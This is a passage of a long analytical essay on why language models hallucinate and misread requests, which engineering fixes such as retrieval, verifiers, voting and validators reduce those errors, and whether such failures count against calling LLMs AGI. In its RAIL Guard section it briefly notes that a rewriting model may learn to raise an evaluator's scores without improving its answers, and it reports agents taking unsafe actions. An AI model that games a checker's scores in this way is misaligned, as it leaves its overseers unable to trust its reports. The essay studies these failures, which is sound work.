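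A penalty for wrong answers can make declining better than guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). Declining scores zero, so answering is better only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should decline. The table gives the expected score for answering.

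| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if more than this sure | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.

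The team told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 about equivalent scoring rules and asked them 4,326 factual questions. The models declined to answer more often when the penalty for a wrong answer was higher. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four were still overconfident enough to score below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

This experiment changed the instructions but not the training, so it doesn't show that right-or-wrong grading made the models overconfident. A stronger test would train copies of the same model under different scoring rules and compare how often they guess.

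### Current hallucination rates

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranks models on factual questions from several fields. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a main score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined only about 10%. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 70% of the time instead of declining.

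Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest main score, 54. No model got more than 68% of the questions right, so Carbon answered at most about 14% wrongly. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one at most about 44% of the time. These rates don't show how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use, because the questions are hard even for the best models.

In the ranking, a model's hallucination rate is the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly rather than declining to answer. In an earlier edition, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate as 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can achieve that by declining almost every question it can't answer, so a low rate doesn't mean it knows much.

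The rate of made-up answers also varies widely between models. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species names and told them they could answer "NA". GPT-5 did so for 97.5% of the names, and the smaller GPT-5-nano for 99.5%. The worst model, Llama 3.2 3B, made up information about 92% of them.

### Language without situations

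Frequent guessing doesn't explain why a model would misread an offer of pizza. Morosi and colleagues attribute such errors to what they call a decontextualization bias, a tendency to rely on the form or literal meaning of words without fully using the context. They think the bias arises because models didn't learn language in real situations. A child hears "there's pizza in the oven" in a kitchen, often from someone about to serve it, whereas an LLM learns the sentence mainly from other text. If this explanation is right, models will differ from people whenever a literal reading competes with one that depends on context.

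The twelve models that kept to classical logic fit this prediction. Eight others gave a strengthened reading even where people usually don't, and a strengthened reading is not literal. Morosi and colleagues also count settling on a single interpretation as part of the bias, so both patterns support their account, but an explanation this broad is hard to refute.

The study also didn't vary how much experience of the world the models had. Several, including GPT-4o, can process images, but the team didn't compare these with models that had learned only from text. A direct test would train two networks on the same text and also give one of them video or a robot's experience. Until someone runs such a test, lack of grounding is a plausible explanation that researchers have fitted to the results afterwards.

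Some later results count against a strong version of this explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 never overlooked a hidden requirement in the pairs of everyday requests that Li and colleagues wrote, although it has no experience of driving a car or carrying a couch. Models can evidently learn a lot about situations without taking part in them.

### Combining the meanings of words

Dentella and colleagues suggest that LLMs may lack a compositional operator, a procedure that builds the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words and how they are combined. "Mary deceived Lucy" and "Lucy deceived Mary" contain the same words, but the grammar makes Mary the deceiver only in the first. Someone with such a procedure can understand this structure with any names and verbs. A system that relies on familiar word combinations may do well on common sentences but fail on unfamiliar ones with the same structure.

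If this explanation is right, models' errors should depend on a sentence's structure and persist when its words change. Researchers could test this with many new sentences that put familiar and unfamiliar words in the same structures. Dentella and colleagues inferred that the operator was missing from the models' wrong and unstable answers, without running such a test or examining the networks themselves.

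Goldberg and colleagues' later results with Llama 2 and o1 on the same questions make that inference doubtful. Defenders of the explanation can point to the risk of contamination, and also to the possibility that a network may approximate composition without having a general procedure for it. They would then need to find sentences on which the approximation fails, and o3-mini's trouble with "glart" is a small piece of such evidence.

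### Ability and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, a person's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. A tired reader may lose track of a long sentence even though she knows the grammar. Dentella and colleagues accept this explanation for people's mistakes, because people can usually work out the correct reading on reflection, but they see no similarly straightforward explanation for the mistakes of LLMs. Reasoning models now offer a possible parallel to human reflection, since their intermediate steps give them something like a second look.

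Letter counting is the clearest example. Asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three each time, when the correct answer is one. A model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as eight letters. But a model can still spell words it receives as tokens. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and counted the Ds correctly. Kalai and colleagues nevertheless call V3's failure a sign of a poor model for the task. This is compatible with a performance limit, because V3 may have been able to spell the word but not used the spelling to count.

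Longer reasoning can also help a model use evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tested models on a game of finding the one biased button among four. As the models gathered more evidence, their accuracy rose by an average of 40 percentage points with extended reasoning, 37.1 points more than in the basic set-ups.

But more reasoning isn't always better. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) randomly assigned models to reason briefly or at length. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 points on questions with truly uncertain answers, but did not lower it on similar questions with definite answers. The effect was clear only in three Qwen models. Two frontier models showed a weaker tendency in the same direction, and one small model showed the opposite.

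Prompts can also hide an ability, as GPT-4o's two ratings of the sentence about dogs showed. But testers can too easily blame every failure on the prompt. If a tester tries 50 prompts and reports the one that works, the success may be luck. To show that an ability is intact, testers need to choose a change in advance, such as allowing written steps, and find that it restores the ability on new questions. McCoy and colleagues add that such sensitivity to wording is to be expected from a system trained to predict text.

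### Which errors should disappear?

The table gives the predictions that follow from each explanation. "Scale" means larger networks and more training text.

| Explanation | Test by intervention | What scale should fix | What longer reasoning should fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of likely text | Partly: researchers changed the answers' likelihood, but not the training objective | Errors on tasks and wording that become familiar, but not the whole gap between likely and unlikely answers | Many errors in step-by-step tasks, with some of the gap remaining |
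| Facts missing from the training text | No: a proof, with some supporting data | Errors about facts that larger collections of text repeat | Almost none, because reasoning can't supply an arbitrary fact |
| Grading that rewards guessing | Partly: researchers changed the stated scoring, but not the training | Guesses that become unnecessary because the model knows more | Little, unless the model uses the time to check its confidence |
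| Missing grounding | No: fitted to the results afterwards | Errors about situations that texts often describe | Little, if the model lacks the relevant experience |
| Missing compositional operator | No: inferred from the errors | Errors on common sentence patterns | Little, unless written steps can replace the operator |
| Limits of performance | Yes, for reasoning length and prompts | Some errors caused by difficult text encoding or limited working space | Many counting and calculation errors, but not missing knowledge |

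These explanations can all be partly right. Tokens may make letters harder to count, and a model that is unsure of the count may give a common number instead of the correct one. Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" would encourage the model to state that number confidently.

The easiest errors to remove have been those where the question contains everything the model needs, such as mistakes in counting letters. Neither a larger network nor longer reasoning can reveal a fact that nobody recorded, such as a birthday that was never written down. When asked about such a fact, a model can avoid an error only by finding it elsewhere or declining to answer.

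## Do engineering fixes solve the problem or only reduce it?

Developers already use both of these remedies, having models look facts up or decline to answer. They also give models tools and more time to reason, compare several answers to the same question, and have a second model or a program check the result. Any of these fixes counts as a solution if it prevents the error on new inputs of the same type without human intervention or a special rule for each case.

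An engineer could stop a model from subtracting the five small kiwis by telling it to ignore the size of fruit, but that would be a special rule for one kind of irrelevant detail. To find out whether she had fixed anything more, she would have to test whether the model also ignored irrelevant remarks about prices, colours or the weather in new problems.

The test can also give different results for a model and for the product built around it. For example, a program that recalculates every invoice makes the product reliable without changing the model.

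### Documents, tools and longer reasoning

In retrieval, the harness searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model can then read an obscure birthday in a passage instead of having to recall it. But the search may return the wrong passage, and the model may misread the right one. If the search succeeds for 90% of questions and the model reads 95% of those passages correctly, the model has a sound basis for only 85.5% of its answers. The other 14.5% include misreadings and the guesses that retrieval was meant to replace.

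Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Hallucinations"*, argue that retrieval and guardrails (filters on what goes into or comes out of a model) can make hallucinations rarer but can't eliminate them, because the model still works by association between words. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how many errors remain. On a narrow subject with complete and reliable documents, the number could be very small. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that searching public documents can't replace a lasting memory of the model's own dealings with a user, which change over months. Retrieval also doesn't help a model that finds the right facts but misunderstands what the user wants to do with them.

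Tools let an LLM leave part of the work to a program that does it exactly. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes COCO-TAMP, a robot-planning system that uses an LLM's knowledge of where people usually keep household objects. A conventional program then updates the probabilities of where the objects are as the robot searches. In simulation, this combination cut planning and execution time by 62.7% compared with a system that lacked the LLM's knowledge. When the LLM updated the probabilities itself, the system failed in three of five trials, while the versions with the conventional program completed their tasks. Five trials are very few, but the result fits the expectation that a system works better when each part does the work it is best at.

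For calculation, sorting and counting, a tool can count as a solution because it works equally well on numbers nobody has tried before. The model still has to call the tool when it is needed and give it the right input. A calculator wouldn't have prevented the kiwi error, because a model that subtracts the small kiwis will enter 190 − 5 and get 185.

A simple lookup can also catch some invented package names. Models that write code sometimes tell users to install software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined about 40,000 responses from each of five recent models and found that 3.63 to 5.02% of the package names were invented. In an earlier study of 2024 models, the best rate was 3.59% and the commercial models averaged 5.2%. The typical rate has fallen a little, but the best rate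 hasn't. A harness that looks up every name in the official list of packages would catch any that nobody has registered. It would miss a malicious package that an attacker has already registered, or a real package that does the wrong job.

Longer reasoning gives the model more steps in which to detect a mistake. It works very well for counting letters, but much less well in *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks models' statements against artificial worlds whose true state the testers know. The table gives hallucination rates for the 12 hardest combinations of a grid task and a text format for the grid.

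| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.0% | 17.9% |

Opus 4.6 improved on seven of the 12 combinations, got worse on three and stayed the same on two. The team chose combinations on which at least five models had hallucinated at least 20% of the time, so tasks where reasoning had nearly eliminated errors were less likely to be included. The small gains still show that more reasoning does not remove hallucinations in general.

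### Declining to answer

Developers can train a model to abstain by rewarding "I don't know" more than a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right. After this training, it declines to answer 15 questions it would have got wrong and seven it would have got right. Wrong answers fall from 30% to 19% of the answers it gives (15 of 78), but the user loses seven correct answers. A model that could recognise all its errors would lose no correct answers, but few if any models come close to that.

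Counting refusals as successes can make a model look more accurate than it is. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, GPT-5.4-mini invented package names in 2.15% of its responses, the lowest rate of the five models, although it had the highest rate per package mentioned. Its rate per response was low mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts. Without those refusals, the rate is about 3.1%, close to the 3.39% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rate per response. This is indirect evidence about abstention, because the model may have refused for reasons other than doubt.

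A model that abstains for the right reasons passes the test on invented facts, as GPT-5 nearly did with the made-up species. Abstaining works less well against mistakes about intention. A model that interprets an offer to carry the shopping as an insult may have high confidence in that reading, and so answer instead of abstaining.

### What a checker lets through

Many products rely on a verifier, a program, model or person that checks each output before anyone uses it. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and a verifier catches 90% of the wrong answers and rejects nothing correct. It removes nine wrong answers and accepts the other one along with the 90 correct ones, so 1 in 91 accepted answers is wrong, or about 1.1%. In general,

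share of accepted answers that are wrong = *e*(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *ec*)

Here *e* is the model's error rate and *c* is the share of errors that the verifier catches.

The result is much worse if the verifier can't detect some errors at all. Suppose it can't detect half of them and catches 90% of the other half. It then accepts all five of the errors it can't detect and, on average, 0.5 of the other five. So 5.5 of the 95.5 answers it accepts are wrong, or about 5.8%. The table shows what a second verifier adds in each case.

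| Checking | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| One verifier that catches 90% of errors | 1 | 91 | 1.1% |
| Two such verifiers with unrelated misses | 0.1 | 90.1 | 0.11% |
| One verifier blind to half of the errors | 5.5 | 95.5 | 5.8% |
| Two verifiers with the same blind spot | 5.05 | 95.05 | 5.3% |

Further verifiers with that blind spot would hardly help, because the five undetectable errors would always get through.

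Retrying after each rejection also raises the chance that the verifier will eventually accept a wrong answer. If a model always gets a certain question wrong, and the verifier has an independent 90% chance of catching each error, it will accept at least one wrong answer in ten attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Limiting the number of retries, after which the system gives no answer, keeps this chance from growing further.

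Models are convenient verifiers because they can read ordinary language, but they may make the same errors as the model they check. Samani and Atkeson discuss a 2023 experiment in Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. GPT-4 judged 100 of its own plans, 45 of which were invalid. It accepted 38 of the invalid plans and rejected one valid plan, so 41% of the 92 plans it accepted were invalid, hardly better than the 45% without any check. Later models are probably much better judges, so the experiment is more useful as a warning about the method than as a measure of current ability.

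Choosing a different model as the judge doesn't guarantee independence. Models may have learned from much the same text, and more accurate models agree more often on their wrong answers, so stronger judges may make more of the same mistakes as the models they check. Samani and Atkeson cite a study of molecule design in which every LLM underestimated the same quantity, so averaging their estimates could not have corrected the error. People can make similar mistakes too, but one person often gets right what another gets wrong. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles of the first ARC test scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle. They missed so few, though, that chance alone could explain why they didn't miss any of the same ones.

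An engineer can measure a verifier's blind spot by giving it answers known to be wrong. Samani and Atkeson also advise checking a random sample of outputs even after a model has proved reliable. A system that stops checking can't detect when an update has made the model worse.

### One measured case of evaluate and repair

Some products repair a faulty answer instead of only rejecting it. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested one made by their own company, Responsible AI Labs. It scores each answer from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy, reliability and transparency. If the score is too low, a model rewrites the answer using the evaluator's comments, and the evaluator scores it again.

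The team collected 4,276 answers from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to requests in six fields, including health, law and coding. Of these, 426 (10%) scored below the threshold of 7. The team then tried three ways to raise those answers above the threshold, with up to three attempts each.

| Method | Answers repaired | Counting only the five easier qualities | Usefulness, from 1 to 5 |
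|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again without comments | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| The same model rewrites its answer using the comments | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| RAIL Guard's own model rewrites it using the comments | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The last method would leave only about 0.3% of all 4,276 answers below the threshold, but it lowered the average usefulness of the rewritten answers by 22.3% from its original 4.70. Simply asking again repaired almost half of the answers, which suggests that many of the low scores came from chance variation rather than a fixed inability.

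Rewriting the answers did not, on average, improve their scores for transparency, accountability or inclusivity, and it lowered the scores for accountability. About 93% of all answers fell short on transparency and accountability, and 82.5% fell short on inclusivity. An answer could therefore reach the overall threshold while still failing on one of these qualities. When the same model rewrote its answers, 169 still fell short, and 21 of those were worse than before.

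The product also checked the actions of AI agents, such as changing a file or transferring money, before the agents carried them out. The share of runs with an unsafe action fell from 10.6% without any guardrail to 7.1% with checking and revised plans, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. System administration remained the riskiest area, with unsafe actions in 16.5% of runs even with these measures.

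A model-based evaluator decided which answers had failed and which repairs had worked. This is an important weakness in these figures, because a rewriting model that receives the evaluator's comments may learn to raise its scores without improving its answers. Verma and colleagues did not have people check the scores, but list this as future work. Even if every score is accurate, RAIL Guard only mitigates the problem under the test for a solution, because it does not improve the underlying models' first drafts. The evaluation covers qualities such as privacy and fairness as well as accuracy, so it provides little evidence of whether the models understood the requests.

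### A hundred steps in a row

Small error rates add up in long tasks. If any error in a 100-step task spoils the result, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of success (0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming errors are independent. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 90%.

A system that detects and repairs errors during a task can get the same benefit without improving the model. The table assumes that each step has a 1% error rate and that repairs cause no new errors.

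| Share of errors repaired in time | Chance that all 100 steps end up right |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

If a checker cannot detect half of the errors and catches 90% of the rest, it repairs only 45% of all errors, which gives a 58% chance of success. Some errors also cannot be repaired in time. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code before running it, but no check can recall an email that an agent has already sent to the wrong client.

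*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used repeated sampling to deal with errors at each step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier test, leading reasoning models usually succeeded with up to five or six discs, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

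The team's system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate run of an LLM, which sees only what it needs for that move. MAKER repeats the request until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. It also throws away answers in the wrong format, because a formatting error may come with a reasoning error. In this way MAKER completed a task of over a million steps without error, and relatively small models without extended reasoning were good enough.

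If each answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, then

chance that the vote picks the right answer = *p*^*k* ÷ (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

The table applies this to a model that is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required (*k*) | Errors per step | All of 100 steps right | All of 1,048,575 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | 37% | Practically 0% |
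| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 99% | Practically 0% |
| 3 | About 1 in 970,000 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | About 1 in 96 million | Over 99.99% | 98.9% |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes errors about 99 times rarer, so reliability improves much faster than the cost rises. But the method works only if people define the steps in advance and no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Few jobs come as a list of a million small steps with exact answers. Meyerson and colleagues chose the Towers of Hanoi to test endurance, and acknowledge that a short program can solve it.

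Voting over repeated samples makes a model's most common answer nearly certain to win, whether or not it is right. In Wunderlich's test, GPT-5 gave the correct answer, "drive" to the car wash, in seven of ten attempts. If its true rate is 70%, sampling until one answer leads by three votes would raise its chance of answering correctly to about 93%. GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" only once. If its true rate is 10%, the same procedure would lower its chance to about 0.1%. Repeated sampling can therefore come close to solving random slips, but it makes a consistent misreading even more likely to decide the final answer.

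### When a check can give a guarantee

In the Blocksworld experiment, researchers also checked GPT-4's plans with a symbolic validator, an ordinary program that contains the rules of the puzzle. It checks each plan one action at a time. If the plan lifts a block that has another on top of it, or the blocks end up in the wrong places, the validator rejects the plan and reports the reason. GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. After it revised the rejected plans using this feedback, 88 were valid.

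The remaining 12 problems had no valid plan, but a robot that carries out only approved plans would never have carried out an invalid one. In the formula for checking, *c* is 100% when the validator is correct, so no accepted plan is wrong, whatever the model's error rate. Samani and Atkeson explain that such a check doesn't depend on the LLM's reliability, because it works on whatever the LLM produces. An unreliable model still makes the system slower or leaves more problems unsolved.

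This is possible because someone can state the requirement exactly and a program can check whether a plan meets it. Finding a plan may be very hard even when checking one is easy. The same is true of mathematical proofs, and Lean can check every step of a long formal proof without anyone having to follow the whole argument. A model can help prepare a proof for this check, as Astra did with the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, which still faced independent scrutiny in September, according to the AGI Society. People still have to confirm that the formal statement being proved matches the original conjecture, but this is far easier than following the proof because the statement is much shorter.

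The validator's guarantee covers only what the rules describe. The validator doesn't model friction, so a valid plan can still fail if a block slips out of the robot's grip. Software engineers have the same problem with programs that meet the written specification but don't do what the customer needed.

When a task depends on what someone means or intends, an AI system usually has to work out the specification. Suppose a manager asks the system to sort the customer list by name. The system takes this to mean first names, writes a program and proves that it sorts any list correctly by first name. The proof is sound, but the manager wanted the list sorted by surname. A formal check can't find this mistake, because the specification it checks against already contains it. The manager could write an exact specification herself, but then the system would no longer have to interpret her request.

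Some everyday requirements can be written as formal rules. A programmer could specify that a car has to be at the car wash before anyone can wash it, but she would then need other rules for new tyres, library books and dry cleaning, which the test for a solution excludes. Even a complete set of rules about objects wouldn't show whether "Don't you feel cold?" is a question or a request to close the window. People work that out from the tone, the relationship and the open window, and sometimes they have to ask.

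Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a method that has robots ask the user when they are unsure what to do. An LLM proposes several possible next actions and scores how likely each is to be right. The designers set a threshold using example instructions with known correct actions. Given a new instruction, the robot acts if exactly one action scores above the threshold, and otherwise asks the user to choose. If there were two cups on the table and the user said "Bring me the cup", the robot would probably ask which one.

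KnowNo can guarantee, with a probability the user sets (say 90%), that the actions it keeps include the right one. The guarantee holds only if new instructions resemble the examples. The method also needs a person whenever an instruction is unclear, so it isn't a solution by the test used here. But people often ask each other what they mean, and it is sensible for a robot to do the same at the right moments, though it would be of little use if it asked about every cup.

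### Where does the system end?

Most of these fixes are outside the model. An accountant may use a spreadsheet, keep notes and have a colleague read her report, and nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence. One can argue that we should likewise judge the model together with its harness, since that is what people use. OpenAI adds that benchmarks rarely measure a model in isolation, because settings, prompts and the harness always affect the score.

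Critics reply that people built the harness. If engineers watch a model fail, find out why and add a component to fix it, the improvement shows that the engineers can handle new problems. Chollet made the same point about chess programs. Tests with the ARC-AGI-3 games give it some support. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its public games, then tested them on games the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the score stayed at 0%. ARC Prize reports that in a later contest, one of the three winning entries got its best result with all of its extra machinery switched off. Its author had also found that scores on the public games didn't reliably predict leaderboard results.

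*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) proposes distinguishing aids that extend an ability a system already has from aids that stand in for one it lacks. A tester can check which kind an aid is by removing it or by testing the system again later. If a model scores 70% on reasoning problems today and 30% on similar ones in a new session tomorrow, Reynolds would not count the 70% as a lasting ability. If a model answers well with retrieval but invents facts without it, the high score measured the database.

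Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter, which shows how hard it can be to apply this. One could say that the adapter stands in for a missing ability, since Astra scores 37 points lower without it. With the Standard harness, Astra had only its own notes to rely on. A person who knew she would forget her train of thought after every move would write out her plans in full. By that standard, Astra's notes were good but insufficient.

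The adapter, however, mostly adds the model's own earlier reasoning. In July, OpenAI said the official harness had held back Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by deleting its private reasoning after each action and dropping the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI switched on the two settings that the adapter also uses, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

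OpenAI already used those settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so they were not made to fix performance on ARC's games. It had also trained its models to work with their reasoning visible. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet similarly accepts general settings that are available to every customer, but rules out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He admits that accepting such settings makes comparisons between companies less equal, and asks companies to report their settings and costs.

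The critics' objection has little force against the 99.9% score, because the adapter contains no knowledge of the games and the human players also kept their thoughts from one move to the next. The objection is much stronger against a harness full of advice for particular games, or a product with a special rule for car washes, because these help only with failures an engineer has already seen. The 62.7% score is still better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the gap between the two scores shows how much Astra depends on keeping its reasoning between moves.

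Neither score measures the lasting memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found missing in GPT-5, because the adapter only preserves what the model works out during a single game. A test of whether Astra had learned anything lasting would involve teaching it a game, closing the session and testing it on the same game a week later without the saved record.

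## Does the way these systems fail count against calling them AGI?

If Astra had forgotten the game after a week, it would have failed at something most people manage without effort. How much such a failure counts against calling a system AGI depends partly on the strength of the case in its favour. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks build that case on behaviour, and their argument in *Nature* has four steps:

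1. People credit one another with general intelligence because of how they behave, talk and solve problems. They don't look inside anyone's head first.
2. Current LLMs show behaviour of the same sort, and much of it is stronger than anyone demands of a person.
3. The best explanation of this behaviour is general intelligence, in LLMs as in people.
4. LLMs therefore have general intelligence.

Philosophers call step 3 an inference to the best explanation, a term Chen and colleagues also use. Someone who wakes to wet streets and wet roofs concludes that it rained, because nothing else explains both so well. She would be less sure if she knew that a film crew with rain machines had been working outside. Critics can challenge the argument in the same way, by finding another explanation for the models' successes, and the models' errors may point to one.

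The evidence for step 2 comes in three tiers, which Johnson summarizes:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues judged in February that leading models had reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because hardly any person reaches it. For the first tier, Johnson mentions a March 2025 test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified real people as human. A machine can't be more human than a person, so the judges must have relied on misleading signs. The result still shows that GPT-4.5 could hold a conversation, which is all the first tier requires.

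Chen and colleagues answer every objection by the same rule, that nobody should demand more of a machine than of a person. The philosophy news site Daily Nous includes extracts in its discussion *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They say hallucination is becoming rarer and wouldn't rule out general intelligence anyway, because people have false memories, biases and perceptual illusions and often assert them confidently. Critics also object that LLMs need far more examples than a child does. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach her level plays as well as one who reached it in a year.

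The reply about "alien" intelligence matters most for the argument from errors. People would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it answered their questions by radio. An octopus can control each of its eight arms independently, but nobody thinks people lack general intelligence because they can't do the same. Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) loosely paraphrases the reply as saying that people show a bias towards their own kind of mind when they dismiss a model's intelligence as fake because it miscounts the letters in a word, even though it solves a hard engineering problem.

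Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, found an inconsistency in the article. It starts from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but then treats the demand for those that involve a body as a bias towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the article slips from general intelligence to AGI. The radio alien could have general intelligence and still fall short of a definition that lists human tasks.

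### Other explanations for the successes

Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that tests isolate narrow skills and that developers increasingly train models to pass them. They cite a study of medical AI in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, so their right answers didn't show that they had used it. They add that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The birds succeeded even with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly.

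But the pigeons had only one skill, whereas Chen and colleagues argue from the breadth of what LLMs can do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition as the original standard for AGI. That definition supports their demand for success in many environments but not their point about processes, because it doesn't specify how an agent must succeed.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that people and LLMs are not comparable black boxes. Nobody has another explanation for human thought, but engineers built LLMs and know that they work by predicting tokens. He thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that it can't fully account for.

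No computer could meet that standard, because everything it does results from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by the activity of nerve cells, people would still be intelligent. "It predicts tokens" also describes the task without explaining how the network does it so well, and Bergen says nobody understands that in detail.

A more specific rival explanation is that the models imitate what people have written. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes this point on Daily Nous with an analogy. A shopper can usually recognise a real apple at a glance, but a glance is no longer enough if she knows that many people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, a good essay by a person without a phone is better evidence of intelligence than one by a model trained on millions of essays.

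Maudlin also imagines a gigantic table with a suitable reply to every possible message. It would converse perfectly without any intelligence, so behaviour alone can't prove intelligence. But an inference to the best explanation doesn't need proof. Maudlin accepts that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe, so no actual model can work that way. He thinks LLMs show that a much smaller unintelligent system can do nearly as well, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

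Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, adds that engineers design LLMs to produce the signs by which people recognise thought, so judging the models by those signs is circular. This objection applies well to fluent conversation but less well to computer code, because code either runs or doesn't. Salvaggio also accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

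He would still say only that a model behaves as if it knows the law. The philosopher Edward Feser, in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), likewise insists that one must first settle what it would mean for a machine to have intelligence, and accuses Chen and colleagues of assuming what they need to prove. Such doubts come from the worry that a simulation of intelligence isn't the real thing. John Searle's example is a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book so well that his written replies pass for a native speaker's.

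Whether a simulation falls short of the real thing depends on what it simulates. A simulated storm produces no real rain, but a simulated calculation does produce a real sum. If general intelligence means the ability to solve many kinds of problems, a good enough simulation has it. If it requires an inner understanding that behaviour can't reveal, neither test scores nor errors can show whether a system has it.

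### Errors unlike human ones

Elisa Freschi, another commenter on Daily Nous, rejects the comparison between human and machine "hallucination". In her view a model just picks the wrong statistical match, which is why it can make mistakes completely unlike a person's.

Even if she is right about the mistakes, they show that LLMs lack general intelligence only if a generally intelligent system must fail in the ways people fail. Morris and colleagues reject that requirement by judging what a system can do, not how it does it. Hendrycks and colleagues use a human standard, but it measures how well a system performs, not whether its mistakes look human.

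The premise also has the strange consequence that a model would move closer to general intelligence by learning to copy common human mistakes, and further from it by avoiding them, as the stronger models did in Studdiford and Lupyan's study. David Duffy, who replied to Freschi, compares LLMs to people with neurological disorders such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory and can lead patients to invent events without realising it. Most people don't make such mistakes, but Duffy sees no reason to deny that the patients are generally intelligent.

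An error unlike any a human would make still counts against calling a system AGI if it shows that the system lacks an ability. If AGI is defined as the ability to do nearly all the cognitive tasks people can do, a failure matters because the system can't do the task, whether or not the error resembles a human one.

Errors can also reveal how a system achieved its successes. A teacher who finds the same strange mistake in two neighbours' essays suspects copying, and then doubts the good paragraphs too. Similarly, GPT-4 is much more accurate with likely messages than with unlikely ones, which suggests that its correct answers came partly from familiarity with the text. Such evidence weakens step 3 for the tasks where researchers find it, but it doesn't show that the same explanation covers everything else the model can do.

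### How much unreliability is too much?

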